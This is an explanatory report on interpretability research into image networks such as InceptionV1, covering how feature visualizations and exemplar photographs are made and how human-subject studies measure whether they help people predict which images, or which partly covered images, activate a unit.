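# Human-subject studies of whether feature visualizations help people predict model behaviour

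## Units, feature visualizations and prediction tasks

Feature visualization is a technique for showing what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A computer generates an image that activates the chosen part as strongly as possible, and a person infers from the image what the part detects. The technique belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain in human terms how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and researchers have used it mostly on networks that classify photographs. To test whether these inferences are correct, researchers show people such images and ask them to predict what the network will do.

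### Units and their activations

An image network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, and passes it through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the type that the first studies used, each layer contains many small filters. A filter slides across the image or the previous layer's output and produces one number at each position. The number is high where the local patch matches the filter's pattern of weights. The numbers from all positions form a map called a channel. Training sets the weights, and after that the same photograph always produces the same numbers.

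Here, a unit is a whole channel of a convolutional neural network (CNN), and its activation is the average of the channel's map over all positions. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses "unit" in the same sense. Averaging discards information about position, so a small striking pattern and a faint texture across the whole picture can produce the same activation. In a map with nine positions, for example, a value of 9 at one position and 0 elsewhere gives an activation of 1, and so does a value of 1 everywhere. Activations also have no natural scale, so an activation is strong only in comparison with the same unit's activations on other images.

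When a network learns to sort photographs into classes, its units don't come with labels, so researchers have to find out afterwards which property of the image drives which unit. Much of this work has used InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in one of its early layers that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation, and a deeper unit that responds to dog heads in any pose. It also describes a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Mixtures like this led later researchers to look for features in combinations of units, for instance with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a large set. According to *Learned Features*,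 a chapter in an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, InceptionV1 has over 5,000 channels, which makes a picture that sums up a unit at a glance appealing.

### Making an image that activates a unit

The usual way to produce such a picture is activation maximization, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image, the reverse of training. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the methods, credits the technique to Erhan, Bengio and others.

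The computer starts from random noise and runs it through the network to obtain the unit's activation. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves for training, then gives the gradient: for every pixel value, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased slightly. The computer changes all the pixels by a small step in the direction that raises the activation, runs the new image through the network, computes a new gradient, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, the aim is to find

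$$x^* = \arg\max_x \bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

where *x* is the image, *a(x)* the unit's activation and *R(x)* a regularizer, a penalty that grows as the image departs from what a natural picture looks like. Each round applies the update

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

with two step sizes that the researcher picks by experience. The procedure climbs to a local peak, which need not be the highest one.

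Without the penalty, the activation climbs but the image looks like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image that a classifier labels "bell pepper", though no person would recognize a pepper in it. That classifier takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, which gives about 155,000 values to adjust. Tiny changes to each of them can add up to a large change in activation without forming any shape. Natural photographs consist mainly of smooth variation, so the network's training images contained few such fine-grained patterns. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) links the effect to adversarial examples, inputs with small perturbations that people barely notice but that change a network's output. The network's architecture probably contributes too. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that made the technique widely known, Olah,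 Mordvintsev and Schubert point to layers that skip or merge positions and so leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, though they say they do not fully understand where the noise comes from.

Researchers therefore restrict the search. One option is to penalize fine detail, either through total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, or by blurring the image slightly at every step. Both methods also suppress genuine edges. Another option is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, which removes the effect of patterns that depend on exact pixel positions but preserves that of recognizable shapes. The strongest restriction is a learned prior, which limits the search to images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that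 it may then be unclear what came from the unit and what from the prior.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) optimized most of its images for 2,560 steps, and at each step it jittered the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees and jittered it again. It also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its raw pixels, which slows the growth of fine detail. The first studies with human participants tested images made with this method. More recent methods are similar. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies similar regularizers to diffusion models, which generate images.

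### Exemplars, and the claim that synthetic images show causes

A much simpler way to illustrate a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and keep the photographs with the highest activations, often the top nine. These photographs, called the unit's exemplars, look natural because they are real. A researcher can also inspect photographs further down the ranking to see what activates the unit moderately.

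Photographs that activate a unit can leave it unclear what the unit responds to. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, Nguyen and colleagues note, either the bird or the branch could be responsible. More photographs help only if some of them show one without the other, which is less likely when the two usually occur together. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of dog eyes, which usually appear in dog faces, so a row of dog photographs fits both a unit that responds to the eye and one that responds to the whole face.

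Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert claim that optimization resolves the ambiguity because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". They argue that the optimizer starts from noise, which contains neither eyes nor faces, and adds only what raises the activation, so if eyes appear without the rest of a face, the eyes must have caused the activation. *Zoom In* makes a stronger claim about its curve-detecting units, that the visualization establishes a causal link because everything in the final image is there to make the unit fire more. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the same series, describes the method as "running it in reverse" and getting a curve.

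The argument is sound for the term *a(x)*, but the image also depends on the regularizer *R(x)*, which can produce smoothness, plausible colours and, with a learned prior, entire objects. Optimization usually settles on one typical image, so *Feature Visualization* sometimes adds a term that pushes several images of the same unit apart, and it reports that this can cause unrelated artifacts to appear, "such as eyes". A single image can also mislead. For one unit, plain optimization produced what looked like the top of a dog's head. More varied images suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture, and exemplars broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. Olah and his co-authors therefore recommend looking at both optimized images and exemplars.

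Other objections concern how much a unit's maximum can reveal. Zimmermann and colleagues note that knowing the peak of a mathematical function leaves most of the function unknown. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), who ran the first test of these claims on people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, point out that a unit may also respond at 70% of its maximum to something the peak image does not contain. They also ask whether the attractive images in publications represent a network's units in general. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) has since questioned the reliability of feature visualizations more broadly.

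Neither kind of image has replaced the other. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) still describe a trade-off in which searching a finite dataset may find only weakly activating images, while optimization produces strong activations from images unlike anything in nature. Even if a synthetic image did isolate what activates a unit, experiments would still be needed to test whether people can identify that cause from the image.

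### Prediction as a test of understanding

In 2017 most researchers judged explanations by whether they looked sensible. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, called this standard "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed, among other things, simplified experiments with human participants. In forward simulation, the participant receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also receives the model's output and says what to change to get a different one.

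In later studies, the experimenters often change the input themselves. In the counterfactual test of Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, participants see explanations of the model's behaviour on original inputs and then predict its behaviour on altered versions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual simulation" in this sense, as does this report from here on. Both forward and counterfactual simulation can be applied to single units, with a set of reference images, either synthetic or exemplars, as the explanation. In forward simulation, the participant predicts which of the new query images activates the unit more. In counterfactual simulation, the experimenter alters an image, for instance by covering part of it, and the participant predicts what happens to the activation.

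The difference between the tasks matters for the causal claim because a person can do well at forward simulation on ordinary photographs after learning only what tends to accompany the cause of a unit's response. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes and a participant concludes that it responds to dogs' faces. The participant will still correctly choose a photograph of a dog over one of a lorry. The mistake becomes apparent only when someone covers the eyes and leaves the rest of the face visible. Zimmermann and colleagues argue on these grounds that predicting the effect of an intervention is central to causal understanding.

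Experimenters can check a prediction by running the query images through the network, whereas a clarity rating records only how well participants feel they understand. A participant who wrongly believes a unit detects faces may still find its reference images perfectly clear. *Learned Features* warns of an "illusion" of interpretability, in which a viewer who has seen a unit respond to daisies believes they understand the network. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures understanding through forward simulation. It treats abilities such as prediction as evidence of understanding, following an account in which no single ability captures the whole of it. A person may predict correctly from a wrong rule, or from general knowledge of photographs without using the explanation.

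### Forced choice and how to read its scores

Participants cannot sensibly guess an activation as a number, because the scale is arbitrary. Many of the experiments instead use a two-alternative forced choice, in which the participant sees two query images and must pick the correct one, so chance level is 50%. The format also avoids a problem with yes-or-no questions, where a participant inclined to say "yes, this activates the unit" will catch every real case but also raise many false alarms. Doshi-Velez and Kim's "binary forced choice" is a different task, in which people pick the better of two explanations and no answer is wrong.

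Because the scale starts at 50%, raw percentages look more impressive than they are. A common correction assumes that on every trial the participant either knows the answer or guesses at random. If *k* is the share of trials they know, they answer all of those correctly and half of the rest, so the share of correct answers is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

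A hypothetical participant who gets 30 of 40 two-choice trials right scores 75%, which the correction for guessing turns into 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. If people either know an answer or guess at random, this participant knew the answer on 20 trials and guessed on the other 20, getting 10 of those right. But people often have a hunch that is better than chance, and a participant with such a hunch on every trial could also score 75% without being certain of any answer. Others confidently hold a wrong theory and score below chance. The corrected figure is therefore best treated as a rescaled score, not as the share of answers the participant knew.

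About one in four people who guess on 20 two-choice trials will get at least 12 right, so a single participant's score of 60% is weak evidence that they can do better than chance. Averages over hundreds of trials vary much less.

A score above 50% also does not show that the explanation helped. In some tasks people can do better than chance without any reference images, for instance by assuming that the most prominent object matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study of explanations for question-answering models, deals with this by having the predictor answer first without the explanation and then with it. Studies of image units can make the same comparison with a control condition that omits the reference images. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that participants reach 80% with reference images and 60% without. After the correction, these become 60% and 20% of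 trials known, and the images account for the 40-point difference. Scores also depend on the query images, since it is easier to tell an image that activates a unit very strongly from one that barely activates it than to rank two images with similar activations. Equal percentages from two experiments can therefore reflect different degrees of understanding.

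## Picking the image that excites a unit: the first laboratory study

In October 2020, Borowski and colleagues at the University of Tübingen published the first experiment in which people predicted the activations of single units inside a network. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2021. Earlier experiments on explanations had asked participants about a model's final decisions, such as which class it would assign to a photograph. The Tübingen group wanted to know how much people learn about a unit from synthetic images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and included exemplars only as a simple baseline.

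### The task and the two experiments

Participants sat in a darkened room, 60 centimetres from a screen, with their chin on a rest. In the standard layout, nine reference images on the right of the screen activated a unit strongly, and nine on the left activated it weakly. Two photographs, the query images, appeared in the centre, and the participant chose which one also activated the unit strongly. Each photograph came with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, for "not confident", "somewhat confident" and "very confident", so a single click recorded both the choice and the confidence. A green box then appeared around the correct photograph. Participants had no time limit, but the computer recorded their response times.

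The images on the left pushed the unit's activation well below zero, which was possible because the researchers measured it before the step at which the network replaces negative values with zero. Participants therefore had evidence about both what excites the unit and what suppresses it.

Borowski and colleagues told participants without a background in neural networks that a computer program has "favorite images" and "non-favorite images", and that the task was to find another favourite. Their project page describes the task more simply, as saying which of the central images is more similar to those on the right. That is a fair description of what success requires, so a participant can score well by matching the images' general look, without forming any idea of what the unit detects.

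The network was InceptionV1, which contains nine blocks of layers called Inception modules. Each module has four parallel branches. Three end in filters of different sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5), and the fourth, the pooling branch, first takes the strongest value in each small neighbourhood. For Experiment I, the researchers randomly chose one unit from every branch of every module, 36 in total, and added nine that they considered especially easy to interpret. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part. Each person was tested on every unit three times, once with synthetic reference images, once with exemplars and once with no reference images, and the query photographs differed each time. This came to 135 main trials per person, plus practice trials and a few repeats.

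Experiment II had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people, and used 80 units from every second module. It compared the two groups and varied the number and kind of reference images. In both experiments, some trials were attention checks in which one of the two query images was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of 180 of these in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II, so carelessness can't explain much of the results below.

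### Query images from the extremes

The researchers wanted to measure the best performance that feature visualizations allow, so they made the choice between the two photographs as clear as they could. For each unit, they ranked the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set by activation. On each trial, they took the wrong answer from the 20 photographs with the lowest activations and the right answer from near the top of the ranking. Because of a small programming error, which they found only afterwards, the right answers in the standard layout came from ranks 91 to 110, which is still within the top quarter of one per cent.

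A rough idea of a unit's preference would therefore usually have been enough to answer correctly. The authors say that their result may not carry over to less extreme queries, and accuracy did fall when later experiments used such queries. The scores are best understood as an upper limit for this type of explanation on this network.

Borowski and colleagues showed different participants different photographs for the same unit, accepting the extra variability so that the result would not depend on a few particular pictures.

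### Accuracy, confidence and speed

In Experiment I, participants chose correctly on 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic reference images and 92 ± 2% with exemplars (margins are two standard errors). Without reference images, they were close to chance. The synthetic images clearly helped, but participants made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with exemplars. After correction for guessing, the two scores are 64% and 84%.

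On the trials they got right, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with exemplars and were much more often very confident. So their higher accuracy with exemplars did not come from longer inspection. At the end of the session, the researchers repeated six trials from each condition. Participants mostly gave the same answers when they had reference images of either type and were less consistent without them, although many said they remembered the repeated trials.

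Exemplars kept their advantage in most layers and in all four branches. Units in the lowest and highest modules were slightly harder than the rest with both types of image. With synthetic images, early units were no easier than later ones. The researchers had expected them to be easier because they tend to respond to simple things such as stripes, colours and textures. They suspect the synthetic images were worse than they could have been because they used the same optimization settings for every layer and included the term that pushes several images of one unit apart. The study therefore tested one method at its published settings, and a better-tuned version might have done better.

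Experiment II repeated the comparison with the same layout of nine strongly and nine weakly activating references. Participants were correct on 91 ± 3% of trials with exemplars, almost the same as before, but on only 72 ± 4% with synthetic images, ten points lower than before. This time, 60 of the 80 units were new, none came from the hand-picked set, more than half of the participants were lay people, and each participant answered fewer trials per layout. The design doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

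A year later, Zimmermann and colleagues, largely the same group, made a third measurement by repeating the experiment online with 260 paid crowd workers, as a preliminary to their own study. They tested only units from the 3×3 branch, and each worker saw only one type of reference image. Workers answered correctly 84 ± 3% of the time with exemplars and 65 ± 3% with synthetic images, a difference about twice as large as in the laboratory. Exemplars helped more than synthetic images in all three measurements, but accuracy with synthetic images ranged from 65% to 82%.

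### One image or nine, with or without counterexamples

Publications often illustrate a unit with a single synthetic image. To test how useful such an image is, Borowski and colleagues compared four layouts in Experiment II, which showed one or nine strongly activating images with or without an equal number of minimally activating ones.

With a single strongly activating image, participants scored 64 ± 5% for synthetic images and 73 ± 4% for exemplars. (These figures come from the paper's results section; its abstract gives 65% for synthetic images.) This layout is the closest to what readers of articles and visitors to unit galleries usually see. Accuracy with the synthetic image was only 14 points above guessing, even though the query images came from opposite ends of the activation scale.

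Participants scored higher when they saw more images and when the layout included minimally activating ones. Going from the sparsest layout to the fullest raised the score for synthetic images by 8 points and the score for exemplars by 18. A plausible reason exemplars gained more is that nine photographs of different scenes have little in common apart from what the unit responds to, so the shared element is easier to spot. Synthetic images all come from the same optimization procedure and share a certain look regardless of the unit. The experiment did not test this explanation.

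The minimally activating images also let participants answer by elimination. In conversations after the experiment, some said that if one query photograph obviously belonged with the minimal images on the left, they chose the other. This is a legitimate way to answer the question, but it does not require knowing what excites the unit. A high score in the fullest layout can therefore mean that people know what suppresses a unit and little else, and scores from layouts with and without minimal images do not measure quite the same knowledge.

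### Experts and lay people

Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than non-experts, but found no significant difference (p = .44). Both groups did better with exemplars than with synthetic images (p < .001).

The groups were too small for a non-significant result to rule out a real advantage for the experts. With groups of 10 and 13 people, a standard power calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 standard deviations or larger. The error margin on the synthetic condition in Experiment I implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points. If the spread was similar in Experiment II, the study would probably have missed a real advantage of 5 points for the experts. For the online replication, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that they needed 130 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect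 half as large as the one in the laboratory. That calculation used deliberately cautious assumptions about how noisy crowd workers' answers would be.

The researchers also grouped the experts by experience, from people who only knew convolutional networks to people who had used feature visualizations. With synthetic images, accuracy fell with experience in Experiment I but rose in Experiment II. Some subgroups had only one person, so these contradictory trends are probably noise. Participants from computational neuroscience, where scientists also generate images that excite particular cells in animals, did about as well as those from machine learning.

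The comparison does show that lay people can do the task. After a short explanation in terms of favourite images, thirteen people without training in neural networks scored well above chance and benefited from exemplars in the same way as the experts. This supports the paper's conclusion that later studies could recruit lay participants, which the group went on to do. It doesn't show that expertise is useless for understanding units in general, because the task depends on looking carefully at pictures, which lay people do as well as anyone, and participants could count as experts without knowing InceptionV1's units in particular.

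### Hand-picked units

Experiment I included nine hand-picked units to test whether the units in published articles are unusually easy to interpret. All nine belong to the pooling branch. Seven are units that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert selected for an overview in their 2017 article. The Tübingen group chose the other two because the overview had no suitable unit in the last two modules.

Participants did slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, but the difference was not significant for exemplars (p = .59) or for synthetic images (p = .18). An analysis that combined both types of reference image found a significant effect (p = .035). Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking matters little if at all. That seems reasonable, though the experiment was not well suited to testing this. Participants already scored above 90% with exemplars, which left little room for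 them to do better on easier units, and only ten people took part. The hand-picked units also came from one branch and the random units from all four, so the comparison mixes the effect of selection with any effect of the branch.

The hand-picked units were still informative for the main question, because synthetic images should work best on units that the method's inventors chose as good examples. Even on these units, participants were more accurate with exemplars than with synthetic images.

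### How intuitive the images seemed

The researchers also asked participants how intuitive they found the synthetic images. Before the main trials, and again afterwards in Experiment II, each person saw a unit's strongly activating synthetic images together with photographs that strongly activate it. They used a slider from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive) to rate how well the synthetic images as a whole explained the photographs as a whole. They did this for three units, from a low, a middle and a high layer. All three came from the hand-picked overview, which should have favoured high ratings.

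The average rating was close to neutral. Individual ratings varied widely, and the same set of images made sense to one participant but not to another. After many trials with feedback in the experiment, participants rated the images significantly higher than before for only one of the three units, the one from the middle layer.

The conversations after the experiment were also mixed. Participants found some synthetic images intuitive but could not connect others with any concept they knew. A few called them exhausting to understand. Four participants said their first gut feeling was more reliable than further thought. Participants said they had based their choices on colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects, and most had changed their approach as they went along. Lay participants especially said that the feedback after each trial helped them learn new strategies.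 People who look at the same images outside the laboratory get no such feedback, which is one more reason to treat the scores as an upper limit.

### An easy unit and a hard one

In Experiment I, each unit received ten answers per condition, one from each participant, so the figures for single units are rough. They still give an idea of what made the task easy or difficult.

One of the easy units, in the pooling branch of the second-to-last module, was among the two that the Tübingen group had hand-picked. All ten participants answered correctly, both with synthetic images and with exemplars. Zimmermann and colleagues later used a unit with the same position in their instructions for crowd workers, because its synthetic images show fairly clear bird-like structures. The easy units generally seemed to respond to recognizable parts of objects or to distinct shapes, such as round rather than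 angular ones. The two ends of the scale often differed obviously, for example with dogs at one end and people at the other.

The unit that was hardest to judge from synthetic images was in the 5×5 branch of a module in the middle of the network. Only four of ten participants chose the right photograph, about as many as would by guessing. The synthetic images differed a lot from one another, and their common features matched no familiar concept, so Borowski and colleagues were themselves unsure what to look for. With exemplars of the same unit, nine of ten participants were right. Evidently the unit responds to something that people can recognize in photographs but could not identify from the synthetic images.

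Exemplars were better on average, but not for every unit. For one unit in the last module, nine of ten participants were right with synthetic images and only four with exemplars, which were unusually varied.

One unit of intermediate difficulty seemed to respond to eyes, a small detail in most photographs. Eyes appeared to be present in both its exciting and its suppressing synthetic images. One trial asked whether a photograph of a frog belonged with the eyes and limb-like shapes on one side or with the eyes and earthy colours on the other. Eight of ten participants still answered correctly for this unit with synthetic images, and nine did with exemplars. The authors admit that they were often surprised when people found the right answer and that they don't know how people did it. Participants may have noticed something real that is hard to put into words, or they may have picked up on a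 general resemblance, perhaps in colour, that happened to lead to the right answer, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Do exemplars have an unfair advantage?

The exemplars were meant only as a baseline, and their success may reflect their resemblance to the correct query photographs. Both came from the same dataset and were close together in the same activation ranking, so they tend to share objects, backgrounds and lighting that have nothing to do with why the unit responds. Synthetic images look unlike anything in the dataset. If participants judged by similarity, the task would favour exemplars even if the synthetic images showed the cause of the activation perfectly.

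Borowski and colleagues anticipate this objection and give two replies. First, people want explanations of how a network behaves on natural inputs, so a test with natural photographs measures the right thing. Second, advocates of feature visualization say its independence from natural images is a strength because it lets the method capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, the greater precision should have helped people predict the unit's responses to photographs, but it did not.

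The first point is hard to dispute if the goal is to predict which ordinary photographs will excite a unit, since exemplars help people do this better, whatever the reason they work. The second point goes further than the experiment supports. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who has seen a row of dog photographs only has to click on the dog, while one who has seen a synthetic image of an eye must search two photographs for a small detail. Exemplars would probably do better here even if the synthetic image did exactly what its advocates claim.

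It is hard to tell how much participants relied on such shortcuts. Zimmermann and colleagues checked 18 of the units from Experiment I with a different pool of photographs and found that exemplars and query photographs seldom belonged to the same ImageNet class. Participants therefore probably didn't rely mainly on recognising the class. The check doesn't exclude coarser matching, however, because ImageNet's thousand classes are so narrow that two breeds of dog count as different classes.

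Synthetic images also usually activated their unit about ten times as much as the exemplars did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization as soon as the activation reached the exemplars' level. The resulting images had little contrast, hardly resembled anything meaningful, and looked no more like photographs than before. This method apparently cannot produce synthetic images that have a natural level of activation and are still useful to people.

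Later work gives some support to the first reply. *Don't trust your eyes* reports that ordinary networks process feature visualizations along largely different paths from natural images, and takes this as a reason to doubt that the visualizations explain how a network handles photographs. On this evidence, synthetic references and natural queries differ inside the network as well as in how they look to a participant, and a test with synthetic queries would only hide the mismatch. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found exemplars more helpful than feature visualizations in every network it covered, so the result was not peculiar to InceptionV1.

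Borowski's doctoral thesis, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), cautiously concludes that people can learn something about a network from feature visualizations, that photographs from the dataset are sometimes more useful, and that a claim has to match the experiment behind it. Comments from reviewers and audience members led the group to test the causal claim in their next study, in which they covered parts of the query photographs.

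## Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

In the matching task, participants could score well even if they mistook something that merely accompanies the cause of a unit's activation for the cause itself. Partly in response to comments from Chris Olah, Zimmermann and colleagues designed a task in which that mistake could lower participants' scores. They released their paper in June 2021, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted it for that year.

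### From causes to predictions

The link between causal understanding and predicting interventions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom the paper cites. If synthetic images show people what causes a unit's activation, they should be able to predict what happens when someone removes the cause from a photograph. They should also do this better than people who have seen only exemplars, in which the cause appears alongside whatever usually accompanies it. Support for the causal claim therefore requires synthetic images to help more than exemplars do, not just more than having no references.

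Failure on such a test is stronger evidence than success. A participant can predict the effect of an intervention correctly for a bad reason, such as assuming that covering the most conspicuous thing always has the largest effect. But if people who have studied a unit's synthetic images cannot predict the effect, they have probably not learned what activates the unit, provided the intervention is precise enough to show whether they have.

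Zimmermann and colleagues let participants choose between two ready-made changes, which made it practical to test hundreds of people. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking participants to devise the change themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues say they were the first to apply a counterfactual test to the activations of single units.

### How a trial works

The researchers ran 599,552 ImageNet training photographs, about half of the training set, through InceptionV1 and ranked them by how strongly they activated each unit. The highest-ranked photographs became query photographs, and those just below them became exemplars.

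For each query photograph, they then searched for the positions where a square patch of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid, left the activation lowest and highest. They saved one copy of the photograph with the patch in each position. The patch is 40% as wide as the image, so it hides about 16% of the picture. The two patches can overlap.

Participants saw nine reference images on the left of the screen and, on the right, the intact photograph above its two partly covered copies. They had to choose the copy that the "machine" favoured more and rate their confidence on the same three-point scale as in the laboratory. In the example trial in the instructions, the reference images contained bird-like shapes, and the photograph showed a bird, a dog and some water. One copy hid the bird and the other hid the dog, so the right answer was the copy in which the bird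 was still visible. The researchers built this example by hand to be easy, and real trials were often harder.

This layout removes a shortcut that may have favoured exemplars in the first study. Both options are copies of the same photograph, with the same scene, lighting and background, so a general resemblance to the exemplars doesn't help participants choose between them. Participants also had no weakly activating references to help them rule out an option.

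A grey or brown square in the middle of a photograph is unusual, so the network might have reacted to the square itself. To check, the researchers compared the network's five most likely classes for the intact and covered photographs, and found that they overlapped for 97.8% of images. This suggests that the square didn't greatly disrupt the network's final output, but it is weaker evidence about a single unit, whose activation could change without changing the top five classes.

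They tested 18 units, one from the 3×3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each of the nine Inception modules. All were among the units randomly chosen for the first laboratory experiment.

### Five groups and two experts

Each participant was in one of five groups, which differed in the reference images they saw. One group saw nine synthetic images, made by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and another saw nine exemplars. A mixed group saw five exemplars and four synthetic images, because researchers often look at both together. The fourth group saw exemplars blurred except for one patch, placed where it preserved the most activation. The clear patch shows the part of each photograph that matters most to the unit. The last group saw no references and had to judge from the query images alone.

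Each group contained 50 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each worker completed 18 main trials, one per unit, mixed with three very easy catch trials. The researchers prepared ten sets of query images, and five workers in each group answered each set. Workers received feedback during practice but not afterwards, unlike in the laboratory study.

The researchers set five exclusion rules in advance and replaced workers who broke any of them. In the groups with references, a worker had to get a whole block of four practice trials right within five attempts, answer at least two of the three catch trials correctly, choose each side at least once, spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions, and take between 90 and 900 seconds overall. The group without references had shorter time limits, and its members did not have to pass the practice trials because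 no answer is obviously right without references. People who never grasped the task could therefore stay in that group but not in the others. If this affected the results, it probably made the references look more useful than they were.

The first two authors also answered every trial in all five conditions, to estimate the best that people could do. They knew the task thoroughly and were certainly trying, but they also saw the same photographs repeatedly and had already labelled the main object in each one for a different analysis. An interpretability researcher new to the images might therefore score differently.

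### How much the references added

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Crowd workers, corrected for guessing | Two experts | Crowd workers' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% | 20% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 34% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Exemplars | 67 ± 3% | 34% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Exemplars and synthetic | 67 ± 3% | 34% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred exemplars | 66 ± 3% | 32% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |

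The margins are two standard errors. The abstract gives 68% for synthetic images and the results section gives 67%, but this difference doesn't affect any conclusion.

Crowd workers without references did significantly worse than each of the four groups given different kinds of references, and those four groups did not differ significantly from one another. Over 18 trials, a typical worker got about 11 right without references and about 12 with them.

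After correction for guessing, synthetic images raised the score from 20% to 34%. Participants with synthetic images scored 64% in the first laboratory experiment, also after correction. The two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but people with synthetic images were clearly worse at predicting the effect of a patch than at telling which of two very different photographs activates a unit more strongly.

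These are averages over 50 people, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. If the groups' errors are independent, the gain from synthetic images is 7 points, plus or minus about 5. The difference between synthetic images and exemplars is zero with the same margin, so either kind could be better by a few points. The results are evidence against the large advantage one would expect if synthetic images isolated the cause and exemplars blurred it.

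Careless participants would also produce scores that hardly differ between conditions, so the researchers looked for signs of inattention. Crowd workers took four to nine seconds per trial, and longer with references than without, which suggests that they studied the references. The experts, two people who had designed the experiment, scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers in each condition. The gap was largest with exemplars, where the experts scored 73%. They scored 69% with synthetic images.

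### Rules that ignore the references

Without references, participants still reached 60%, so the query images must give something away. Zimmermann and colleagues worked out how far several simple rules would get without any information about the unit:

- Choosing the copy whose patch is further from the centre, on the assumption that important things are in the middle, gives 49%, no better than a coin toss.
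- Choosing the copy in which more of the main object remains visible gives 63%.
- Choosing the copy whose patch hides the more uniform area, such as blue sky, gives 63%.
- Choosing the copy whose patch hides the area people are less likely to look at, according to a model that predicts eye movements, gives 61%.

Two of these rules score within about four points of people who had references, and the eye-movement rule scores within about six. The paper concludes that the visualizations add limited benefit.

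The 63% for the main object is the average of the individual scores of three of the researchers, who each judged every photograph. Many photographs have no obvious main object, and for 58 of the 180 trials their judgements were too uncertain or too divided to settle the matter, so the analysis replaced the uncertain answers with coin tosses. When the researchers took the majority vote instead, the rule reached 70%, higher than the crowd workers' average with any kind of reference. The comparison with individual workers isn't quite fair, because pooling three judgements removes some of the noise in each. The 70% score does imply that the rule was right roughly four times out of five on photographs with a clear main object.

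A likely reason is that InceptionV1 learned to classify photographs by the objects in them, and many of its units respond to parts of those objects. In the photographs that activate a unit most, whatever it responds to is also likely to be prominent. A person who knows nothing about the unit but assumes that it responds to the animal rather than the grass will therefore often be right. Similarly, the authors interpret the success of the rule based on eye movements as a sign that the network has learned to respond to the important part of the image.

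People can also beat chance without a useful explanation when no part of the image is covered. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used a later version of the matching task, in which participants see both strongly and weakly activating references. As a control, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what excites it. Participants still chose correctly on 60.0% of trials for one network and 53.6% for another, both significantly above chance. Colin and colleagues attribute this to participants using the weakly activating references to rule out an option. Accuracy without a useful explanation therefore depends on the task and the network.

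### Whether participants gave the same answers

Two groups can have the same accuracy while making quite different choices. To find out, the researchers compared people's answers trial by trial, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of trials on which two people give the same answer, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With two options and the correct answer placed on either side at random, *p_e* is about one half, so kappa is about 2*p_o* − 1. A kappa of 0.33 then means that two people give the same answer on about two trials in three.

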